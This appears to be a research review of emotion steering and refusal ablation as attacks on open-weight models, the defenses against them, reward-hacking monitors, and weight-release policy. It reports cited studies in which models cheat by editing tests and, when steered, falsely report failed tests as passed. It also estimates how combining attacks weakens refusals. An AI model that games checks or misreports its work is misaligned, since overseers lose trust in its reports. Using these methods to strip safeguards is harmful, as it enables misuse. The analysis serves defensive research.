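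But there are also reasons to expect the effects of arousal steering and ablation to overlap. Miao and colleagues steered against the effect of a user's distress on features tied to refusal. This undid more of the model's tilt toward a refusing first word than steering along the refusal direction or a random direction did. If arousal steering acts through the same features, it would have less effect after ablation. Sun and colleagues' word-based explanation also suggests an overlap, because higher arousal would make stock refusal phrases less likely, and an ablated model has already mostly stopped using them.

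A rough calculation shows how much is at stake. The strongest arousal push left Qwen3-14B with about 75% of its original refusals (67 ÷ 89.5). If the same proportion held for the ablated models in Young's study, which is a guess, then the combined refusal rates would be

Qwen3.8-27B: 14.0% × 0.75 ≈ 10.5%

Gemma-4-31B: 40.4% × 0.75 ≈ 30%

So the gain from combining the two methods would be 3 or 4 points for Qwen and about 10 for Gemma. The attacker could do better without emotion steering, by downloading the altered copy of Qwen that refused 1.4% of requests or by using the other kind of weight edit on Gemma. The combination might also damage the model more than either method alone, since ablation sometimes lowers ability by a few points and strong steering breaks output.

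Emotion steering may help a criminal more with agents that work for a long time on a hard task than with getting past refusals, and the useful direction may be away from distress. In Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' tests, subtracting task badness made Qwen and Gemma cheat less, and a criminal would want an ablated agent to do the work instead of faking it. But subtracting too much made Qwen misreport its test results, so this would need careful tuning. Ordinary training for persistence and honesty might work better.

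## Which defenses work when the attacker has the weights?

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data is the best-supported defense against someone who holds the weights, because neither steering nor ablation can bring out facts the model never learned. Attempts to make refusals hard to remove have a weaker record. One of the newest holds up well against refusal-direction ablation, but its developers didn't test it against fine-tuning, which has beaten most earlier defenses of this kind. Nobody appears to have tested any of these defenses against emotion steering, so its effect on a defended model has to be inferred from the most similar attack that researchers have tried.

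An attacker who has the weights can leave out any defense that isn't built into them, such as output filters, monitors that read the activations, and corrections applied while the model runs. These defenses can still help a company that wants its own model to behave well.

### Training refusals to survive disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training comes closest to a defense against emotion steering. The developer searches for changes to the activations that would make the model give harmful answers, then trains the model to behave well despite them. Adding an emotion direction is one such change, so this training could in principle protect against it, at least if the attacker's change is no larger than those used in training.

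Other defenses apply ablation during training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) showed that models hardened against fine-tuning can still fail against simpler attacks, and proposed ART, which trains a model to keep refusing while its refusal direction is missing. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), a study of defenses that deceive the attacker, the escape rate against variants of ablation was still 49% to 68% in ART's own evaluation.

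A newer defense tries to make the refusal direction useless to an attacker. Ablation depends on harmful and harmless requests producing clearly different activations. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained models to reduce that difference, which they measured along the refusal direction as

separability = (average on harmful − average on harmless)² ÷ (variance on harmful + variance on harmless)

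Suppose harmful requests average 6 along the direction and harmless ones average 1, each with a variance of 1. The separability is the squared difference between the averages divided by the sum of the variances, or 25 ÷ 2 = 12.5. If training moves the averages to 3.5 and 3 without changing the variances, separability falls to 0.125, and the direction an attacker calculates has little to do with harm. Shrinking all the activations would not help, because the squared difference and the variances would shrink by the same factor.

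A model could also reach low separability by losing the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To prevent this, the team trained the model at the same time to reproduce its original refusals and answers to harmless requests. They also trained it to refuse even when someone else had written an agreeable opening to its response.

They compared seven defenses on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using four kinds of ablation and a fifth attack that starts the model's answer with agreeable words. These are some of the average harm scores for Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1:

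| Attack | Undefended | Latent adversarial training | ART | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ablation | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Automated search for the best edit | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Agreeable opening | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Low harm scores can mislead, for the same reason that low refusal rates can mislead in steering experiments. With latent adversarial training, Llama-3.2-1B scored only 0.003 for harm but refused 86% of harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues therefore combined several measures:

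overall score = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − wrongful refusals) × share of knowledge kept

INSEP averaged 0.80 on this score across the eight models, compared with 0.56 for the next-best defense and 0.47 for no defense. Every other defense scored lower than no defense on at least one model.

This is strong evidence that INSEP withstands ablation as people now practise it. However, the team did not test two important attacks, fine-tuning (which they treat as a separate threat) and the use of optimization to search for a new direction in the defended model. They say INSEP makes attacks harder, not impossible.

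There is little reason to expect INSEP to stop arousal steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the arousal axis is almost at right angles to the refusal direction, so hiding the refusal direction may not protect against steering along the arousal axis. The training on agreeable openings seems more relevant. If arousal steering works partly by making "Here" more likely than "I can't" at the start of an answer, a model that has learned to refuse a few words later might recover. Brugere and colleagues' results on agreeable openings fit this idea, but the undefended Qwen model already resisted such openings fairly well.

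*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a defense that misleads attackers. The developer plants a strong false signal that appears on harmful requests, so an attacker looking for the refusal direction finds and removes the decoy instead. The defense is meant for attackers who edit weights or change activations but don't fine-tune. It would probably do nothing against emotion steering, because someone who builds a direction from emotional and neutral text never compares harmful requests with harmless ones and so never finds the decoy.

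### Can a model notice steering and resist it?

Some models recover from steering without any special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models toward topics unrelated to the question. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question while the steering continued. But this happened in only 3.8% of cases, and less often in smaller models, which is far too rare to count as a safeguard. The steering also made answers irrelevant, which is probably easier to detect than a change of mood.

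Training a model to detect steering can make it easier to steer. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when someone had added a concept to their activations. The best one detected 95.5% of additions of concepts that were not in its training, with no false alarms. Yet all five models they tested for resistance became easier to steer toward a wrong answer on factual questions, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

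The effect on safety was larger. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5-32B toward compliance, the version trained to detect steering complied with harmful requests 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original. Even without steering, it complied with 23% of them, compared with 1% for the original, so the training itself had weakened the model's refusals.

Incoherent output also explains part of the result on factual questions. At the strongest setting, 55% of the original Qwen model's answers were incoherent, whereas the newly trained model stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer that the steering favored. The training therefore partly removed one of the main limits on strong steering. A detector inside the model is of little use against an attacker anyway, since the attacker already knows about the steering and can ignore the detector's report.

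### Separating emotion from refusal words

To defend specifically against emotion steering, Sun and colleagues propose training models so that valence and arousal no longer affect the probabilities of words that matter for safety, such as those that open a refusal. They have not tested this defense.

For example, suppose arousal is the second of two numbers in a model's activations, and the output vectors are (2, −1) for "can't" and (1, 1) for "Here". Raising arousal by 3 lowers the score of "can't" by 3 and raises the score of "Here" by 3, so the gap between them shifts by 6. If training set the second number in both output vectors to 0, the same increase in arousal would not change either score. The model could still represent arousal and use it for other words.

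The proposal makes sense given the team's word-based explanation, but that explanation covers only part of the effect. Sun and colleagues say that steering may also affect planning or attention in ways they did not measure. A defense that protected only the words would not prevent those effects.

An attacker could also rebuild the emotion axes from the defended model. Training that stopped steering along the old axes from weakening safeguards might not work for the new ones, so the developer would have to recalculate the axes throughout training, as INSEP does with the refusal direction. Even if this fully succeeded, it would protect only against emotion steering, and the experiments with data formats, personality traits and random directions suggest that an attacker could try many other directions.

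Words like "can't" and "sorry" go with unpleasant, subdued moods in human language, so a model that lost this connection everywhere might also write less natural dialogue. Limiting the training to harmful requests would probably avoid most of this problem.

A simpler idea is to train the model on more varied refusal openings, which *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found can weaken ablation attacks. This might also help against emotion steering. If some refusals open with subdued words and others with lively ones, steering that makes the subdued openings less likely should make the lively ones more likely. Xiong and colleagues also call for safety training whose effect lasts further into an answer.

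Researchers could test both ideas on a small model with fairly little compute. They would need to rebuild the emotion axes after the training, steer the model as strongly as they can without making its output incoherent, and count coherent harmful answers as well as refusals.

### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. In the best-known version, TAR (Tamirisa et al., 2024), the developer repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, measures the damage, and adjusts the original weights so that the same kind of attack is less effective.

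Later tests were much less encouraging than the early claims. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left TAR out of their comparison because two earlier evaluations had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that, across the field, developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

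In Hossain and colleagues' own tests, the published TAR version of Llama-3-8B had a harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's under the worst attack. Few developers would accept the loss of accuracy that came with this small improvement. Before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 18% on a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

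The team also applied each of seven defenses, including TAR, to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two defenses cut the Llama models' accuracy to between 7% and 9%, yet the average harmfulness score after malicious fine-tuning was at least 0.70.

The defenses did better against a limited attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. When the team tuned a defense called Booster for this situation, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack was 0.07 instead of 0.56. Under a full-strength attack, the scores for Booster and a version of TAR were 0.82 or higher. Such a defense might help a business that fine-tunes a model on data that accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but an attacker would have no reason to stop at 64 steps or dilute the harmful data.

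TAR prepares a model for changes to its weights, but emotion steering changes only its activations. TAR might still make refusals more robust in general, but the results so far give no reason to rely on that.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues removed the dangerous material before training. They listed terms common in scientific papers that could help someone make a biological weapon. Next, they flagged any training document containing at least two of these terms and sent it to a classifier, a small model trained to distinguish those papers from ordinary biology. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the collection used for the main stage of training.

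They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about the dangerous subjects but did as well as the unfiltered models on other tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the defenses added after training could withstand.

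The team also tried an attack somewhat like emotion steering, in which they optimized disturbances to the model's activations to make it answer as many questions about the missing subjects as possible. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers suspect that the disturbances improved the model's guessing more than its knowledge. An emotion direction should be an even weaker attack, because nobody has optimized it to recover biology knowledge. A filtered model steered into answering would probably give a wrong or vague answer.

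Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle in itself. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run one could run a longer one. They think good training data would be harder to get. The public material they used was a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous information, yet it and its related tests had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

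Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when the question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding a defense called circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations that harmful text produces, largely prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with supplied text defeated every defense tested. This weakness may matter less when the information is easy to find, since a person with the right document could read it themselves. It matters more if the hard part is understanding the document or combining it with others.

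### Newer ways to keep knowledge out

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) builds on filtering by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a mostly harmless document may contain a little unwanted material. The method worked better on larger models.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out documents on an unwanted subject and also used them to make the model worse at that subject. They used medicine as a harmless example. After every 50 steps of normal training on the filtered text, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which made the model worse at predicting it. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model.

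| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering plus DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The growing ratio is encouraging because the models that worry people most are far larger than these. The absolute numbers are less encouraging, since two million tokens is roughly the length of fifteen books, and someone planning a serious attack could collect that much text on many subjects. The figures can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' study, which tested how well larger models answered questions. Matching a small model's predictions of medical text is easier than learning to answer expert questions.

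On test questions, the predictions of Glarou and Jaggi's largest model also worsened considerably more in biology, which overlaps with medicine, than in general subjects. This kind of overlap would probably be a bigger problem for computer crime. A developer can remove much of the specialised literature on dangerous viruses without losing most of biology, but the skills needed to break into a computer system are close to those needed to build or protect one.

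Filtering may also be easier to reverse in some scientific models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment with Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded certain viral genomes from its training data. Fine-tuning the model on those genomes improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities.

### Why filtering doesn't prevent cheating

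Filtering training data has worked for knowledge but not for behavior. Specialized facts come from a small part of the data, so a developer can find and remove most of their sources, but a tendency to cheat, insult people or go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular set of facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the results. Two other teams removed toxic and harmful text from training data, and in both cases the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues examined one team's models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better.

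A coding assistant is useful because it can edit code, and it needs no other ability to edit a test so that a program passes. Even if a developer removed every story about a dishonest programmer from the training data, the model could still work out that changing the test would turn a failure into a pass. The affect directions would be just as hard to remove, since nearly all fiction and conversation contains emotion.

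*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about AI systems behaving well improved a model's behavior more than filtering out discussion of AI systems behaving badly. Many of the added documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it. A model trained only on filtered data would have seen few examples of an AI facing such a choice. Better behavior is valuable in an unmodified model, but an attacker can fine-tune it away or steer against it. If the model lacks knowledge, the attacker has to supply it from another source.

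### Subtracting distress

Subtracting a distress-like direction can sharply reduce cheating, but this defense only helps people who want the model to be honest. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested it on the impossible coding task, where Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of unsteered runs. Subtracting their "task badness" direction at moderate strength cut cheating to 39%. Half that strength cut it only to 83%, and double eliminated it.

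At the moderate strength, Qwen still detected that no honest program could pass the tests. It kept submitting honest fixes for longer, and when it did cheat, it typically did so at turn 62 instead of turn 45. Its scores on four general tests stayed within two points of the originals.

At the steering strength that eliminated cheating, Qwen repeatedly reported failed tests as passed in 13 of 20 runs. Among honest runs, the share of replies that pointed out the contradiction between the tests fell from 99% at moderate strength to 10% at this strength. Qwen stopped cheating largely because it no longer detected the failures that would have led it to cheat.

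False reports of this kind could be worse than cheating for a company that relies on the agent's reports, and ordinary checks could easily miss them. Qwen still solved the possible version of the same task in all 20 attempts, and in that version it was correct to believe that the test had passed. Its mathematics score fell by 5.8 points, but a lower score would not show that the model had begun to misreport test results. Anyone who uses this method needs to test the agent on tasks that it is supposed to fail.

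The content of the direction clearly mattered in Qwen. At the same moderate strength, subtracting desperation cut cheating to 64% and subtracting nostalgia cut it to 83%, while a random direction had no effect. The emotional part of task badness by itself reduced cheating to 33%, compared with 70% for the part unrelated to emotion.

The results for other models were less convincing. In Gemma-4-31B, cheating on an impossible coding task fell from 42% to 20%, and random directions made no significant difference. In GPT-OSS-20B, cheating fell from 18.7% to 4.0%, but one of two random directions reduced it further, to one run in 146. That random direction seems to have made the model reason for much longer and solve more problems honestly. So the method may help GPT-OSS for reasons that have little to do with distress.

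### Monitors and other protections for honest operators

A correction that acts only when needed should have fewer side effects. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, found a direction that distinguishes reasoning about cheating from reasoning that rejects it, then limited how far the activations could go toward cheating. If the limit is 4, an activation of 3 stays at 3 and an activation of 7 becomes 4, whereas ordinary subtraction would change both.

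Meek and colleagues tested limits of this kind, along with other forms of steering, on Qwen3.5-27B. They report that steering reduced cheating significantly without a comparable loss of ability, and that directions found in programming tasks also reduced cheating in other kinds of tasks. Written instructions against cheating also worked well, though they expect such instructions to become less reliable over very long tasks.

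Monitors only read the activations, and the operator decides how to respond. An alarm set at a fixed level of task badness would work poorly, because many honest runs reach the level at which other runs cheat. The change within a run is more informative. When one cheating run of Qwen was compared with one honest run, the cheating run had the larger rise in task badness 77% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide which runs a person should check, but not to stop runs automatically.

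A monitor that works for one kind of misbehavior may be nearly useless for another. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, monitored agents in a text game that offered ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader, and tried to predict bad actions of any kind one step ahead. Flagging the riskiest 20% of steps, as measured by cheating-related activations, caught about 20% of the bad actions, no better than flagging steps at random. Adding the model's uncertainty and facts about the situation raised this to 31%. For explicit cheating, however, the activations alone caught 68% of cases.

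Developers who use steering to improve a product can make the steering safer. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) trains steering directions to keep their intended effect while doing less damage to refusals, which goes further than removing their overlap with the refusal direction. This does not stop an attacker who has the weights, because the attacker would use the original direction.

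The same is true of monitors and of subtracting distress. A developer could build the subtraction into the released weights, but an attacker could add the distress direction back or undo the change by fine-tuning. These protections are still worthwhile for a company that runs an open-weight model as an agent. In that setting, nobody is trying to make the model misbehave, and the danger comes from long, frustrating tasks.

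## How should this evidence affect decisions to release weights?

Developers should include emotion steering among the attacks they test before releasing weights, but the evidence so far gives little reason to withhold a model because of it. A release decision depends mainly on how much harm people could do with the model after the most effective modification available to them, and emotion steering is much less effective than that. It matters to the decision only if combining it with the most effective modification lets people do more harm, and nobody appears to have tested this.

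### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the additional harm that a method or release makes possible. If a new open-weight model explains how to pick a common lock, and free videos already explain it just as well, the release adds almost nothing to the risk of burglary. Tse and colleagues use this idea to decide how much testing a model needs. They recommend the most intensive tests and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well behind.

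An attack such as emotion steering should be judged against what the attacker could do to the same weights by other means. Steering some models toward higher arousal makes them refuse less, but someone who wants fewer refusals can already download versions of many models that rarely refuse.

Some models don't refuse potentially harmful tasks even without emotion steering. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. On such tasks, steering could help an attacker only by improving the model's work.

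Marginal risk is often hard to measure. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that it requires a shared baseline, which is difficult to establish. The baseline also rises with every release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best open model completes 40 of 100 harmful tasks and each of the next ten releases completes 3 more than the last. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the tenth new model completes 70 tasks. For this reason, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, advise developers to also consider absolute risk.

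### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer who withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but a release cannot be undone. People who have downloaded the weights can copy and share them, and the developer cannot change or delete those copies. A repaired version helps only the people who switch to it, and an attacker will keep the old one.

Developers cannot withdraw weights once they have released them, so they have to allow for attacks that nobody has tried yet. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, eight months before Anthropic's study drew attention to emotion directions. In 2026, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered the smaller gpt-oss model toward task badness. The steering did not make the model cheat more, but if it had, the weights would already have been public.

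### Worst-case testing

Most safety tests measure a model as its developer releases it, so they provide little evidence about how it will behave after someone modifies it. In worst-case testing, the developer modifies a private copy to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker would, and measures what it can do.

Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-120b before its release. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained one copy to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They trained other copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They then compared the results with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

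OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the decision to release the weights. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the modified copies fell short of High. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

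Refusals can make a model score far below its actual ability. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified copy scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The modified copy still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four outside biology tests, it scored about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model at the time.

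The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tests, so the training had no refusals to remove, and no version could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Many failures came from poor working habits, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Emotion steering might make the model less likely to give up, since subtracting task badness made Qwen3.6-27B keep trying honest fixes for longer. Assessors should therefore test steering away from distress as well as toward it, because persistence could make an agent more useful to a criminal than desperation would.

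The study could have overestimated or underestimated the risk of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the competing open models the same extra training, so gpt-oss probably looked riskier by comparison than it was. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might have achieved more with the model. The results also don't apply to newer models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that when Anthropic tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3 on known browser vulnerabilities in September 2026, the model wrote working exploits in 12% of attempts.

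OpenAI reported fine-tuning gpt-oss adversarially before release, but few other developers seem to have followed its example. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported doing this.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access, including through a programming interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote this account, which doesn't mention testing a deliberately weakened copy. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic removed the safeguards, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. The staged release gave the partners time to examine the model, but it didn't make the safeguards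 hard to remove.

### Designing a test of emotion steering

Casper et al. and Tse et al. both include steering among the modifications that developers should test. Testing every possible attack is impractical, so developers need a quick way to find out whether emotion steering deserves more attention. The most informative check is whether combining it with the strongest known modification weakens safeguards more than that modification does alone.

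To test whether emotion steering weakens safeguards more than known modifications already do, the developer needs five versions of the model: the original, a copy with emotion steering, a copy with the strongest known modification, a copy with both, and a copy that combines the strongest modification with steering in a random direction. The random steering should disrupt the model as much as the emotion steering does. The developer should also choose the emotion and steering strength on one set of tasks and measure the effect on another. Otherwise, the best of many settings may look effective by chance.

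The tasks should include long agent tasks as well as questions. Each attempt can end in a completed harmful task, a refusal, broken output or some other failure, such as an evasive or wrong answer. Here are invented results for 100 harmful tasks:

| Version | Completed | Refused | Broken output | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 85 | 0 | 10 |
| Emotion steering | 14 | 60 | 6 | 20 |
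| Strongest modification | 60 | 5 | 1 | 34 |
| Strongest modification plus emotion steering | 61 | 2 | 5 | 32 |
| Strongest modification plus random direction | 60 | 3 | 5 | 32 |

Emotion steering by itself prevents 25 refusals, which sounds alarming, but only 9 of them become completed harmful tasks. The other 16 become broken output or other failures. An attacker who can use the strongest modification gains even less from steering:

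marginal gain = 61 − 60 = 1 task

A gain of one task could easily be chance. Suppose steering let the modified model complete 4 tasks it had previously failed, but made it fail 3 it had previously completed. The standard error of the difference would be about √(4 + 3), or 2.6 tasks, so the true gain would be unlikely to exceed about 6 tasks but could be zero. If results still changed on 7% of tasks, the developer would need about 2,800 tasks for a one-percentage-point gain to reach two standard errors. Few developers will have that many realistic harmful tasks, so in practice the test can only set an upper limit on what steering adds.

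The total also counts every task equally. If the one extra task were the step that had kept amateurs from making a weapon, it would matter more than the other 60. The developer should read the answers to any newly completed tasks and repeat those attempts several times.

The same figures can be used to estimate the marginal risk of releasing the model. If the best existing open model completes 55 tasks after the strongest modification and 56 with emotion steering added, the new release adds 5 tasks either way (60 − 55 or 61 − 56). Emotion steering makes both models slightly more dangerous but does not change how much the release adds. The release would add more if the new model were unusually sensitive to steering, which is possible, since Llama was far more sensitive than the two Qwen models.

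Developers should test separately for harmful actions that nobody requested, using innocent tasks in which the model could cheat or destroy data. These results matter most to companies that run the model as an agent and to their customers. Combining them with the results for deliberate misuse in a single score would make both harder to interpret.

### What the law requires

The rules in the EU and California mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose their practices. They leave developers a lot of freedom in how they test. Under the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, as Tse and colleagues summarise them, developers of openly licensed general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must:

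- evaluate the model and test it adversarially
- track and report serious incidents
- maintain cybersecurity protections

A developer could include steering in its adversarial tests. Someone who modifies a model can take on a provider's duties if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a powerful model's refusals might count as such a change, but a criminal who does this privately is unlikely to report it.

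Zhang reports that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern AI and reduce its risks. Zhang also finds that governments have so far responded to weapons and hacking risks mostly by requiring transparency rather than particular technical measures.

The US federal framework is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June executive order, told agencies to design a process for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their advanced hacking abilities. The order doesn't mention open weights, and it states that its early-access section does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

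Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework exempted open-weight models when officials presented it to companies in August. But Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the officials were considering including them. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government finalised the framework in August without publishing it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) listed the models it covers among the open questions in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the exemption still applies.

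Excluding open-weight models from government testing is hard to justify on security grounds. If a test finds a serious problem in a closed model after release, the developer can still restrict access, but the developer of an open-weight model can act only on problems found before release.

In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee recommends that model developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules. Tse and colleagues report that the committee wants these rules to specify prohibited uses and to tell people who download a model about its risks and their own security responsibilities. Such rules might prevent some careless use, but they wouldn't stop anyone who intends harm.

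### What hosting platforms can do

Once a developer has released the weights, the websites that host models have more control over their spread than the developer does. Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites, prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 the site removed a modified copy of GLM-5.3 whose creator had marketed it for hacking. Other models with similar descriptions remained on the site, and the company didn't explain why.

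The number of modified models has grown quickly. In May, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose creators had removed refusals by editing the weights, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's article, published in November, gives a July count of more than 6,500. That count covers several labels for models without safeguards, so comparing it with the May figure doesn't give a reliable growth rate between May and July. Neither figure measures how many people use these models or how many of the models work well.

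Hugging Face's policy concerns what a model is designed for, and a lack of refusals doesn't establish that. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards correctly told Stokel-Walker that a modified model isn't necessarily meant for harm. But the computer security expert Alan Woodward pointed out that a website offering such models to everyone is different from determined criminals removing safeguards themselves. A platform could reasonably keep these models available for research while requiring people to identify themselves before downloading the most capable ones.

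Removing edited models from hosting platforms would do little to prevent emotion steering. An edited model is a very large file that a platform can find and remove, but an affect direction for Gemma-2-27B is only 4,608 numbers, which fit in a short document. Anyone could combine them with the original model, which breaks no rule. A ban on affect directions would also hinder researchers who use them to reduce cheating by models. Platforms can do more good by concentrating on models that can be misused without further changes.

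### Should developers release, wait or withhold?

The research is a good argument for open release, because outsiders needed access to the models' internals to do it. Tse and colleagues add that open models let people keep sensitive data on their own computers, adapt AI to less widely spoken languages, and depend less on a few large companies. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk. Open-weight models also have organised support. In *AISN #78*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report an open letter that summer about the models' importance.

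Research on emotion steering doesn't require the release of every frontier model. Most of the steering experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Some questions need larger models, since results from small ones may not carry over, but vetted researchers could study larger models without a public release.

Supporters also argue that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Zhang doubts this will be enough, because an attacker needs only one successful exploit while defenders have to protect everything. Early polling of experts suggested AI may favor attackers in the short term. Defenders may also be slow to trust unreliable AI tools in the systems that most need protection. The benefit to defenders depends on the model. A hospital, for example, gains a lot from one that finds weaknesses in its software, but only if it has people who can fix them.

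Staged release keeps some of the benefits of openness while giving the developer time to change its plans. The early stages only help with emotion steering if testers can access the model's activations. People who use a model through an ordinary programming interface can't steer it, so months of public use could pass without revealing that steering weakens its safeguards. At least some outside testers need full access to the weights, or a secure way to run steering experiments on the developer's computers. The developer also has to be willing to stop before the last stage, because releasing the weights then is as irreversible as releasing them immediately.

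A developer could also release only part of a model and run the rest on its own servers. Users could then steer only the layers they hold, and the developer could shut down the service. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small withheld parts, at least in small models, and that constant communication between the two parts slows the model down. It isn't yet clear how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold.

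Withholding a model's weights is the only reliable way to prevent strangers from steering it, provided nobody steals them. Zhang notes that government bodies recognise restricting the most capable open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to do so. Competition also makes it hard for one developer to withhold weights alone. The case for caution is stronger because current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, as the machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026.

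Withholding a model's weights achieves little if a similar model is already available. A US company can't stop Chinese developers from releasing theirs, and Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes the growing popularity of these models as a sign of how limited developer-controlled safeguards are. Closed models aren't fully protected either, since customers can sometimes weaken their safeguards through a fine-tuning service. The case for withholding is much stronger when a model is clearly ahead of existing ones, because a delay of even a few months gives defenders time to prepare.

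Emotion steering will seldom change whether a developer should release a model's weights. If fine-tuning can make the model capable of severe harm, the developer already has a reason not to release it. If the model stays fairly harmless after the strongest modification, steering would change the decision only if it made the model more capable. The best hint so far that it could is that Qwen was more persistent when steered away from failure. Long hacking tasks are therefore the most useful place to look for this effect.
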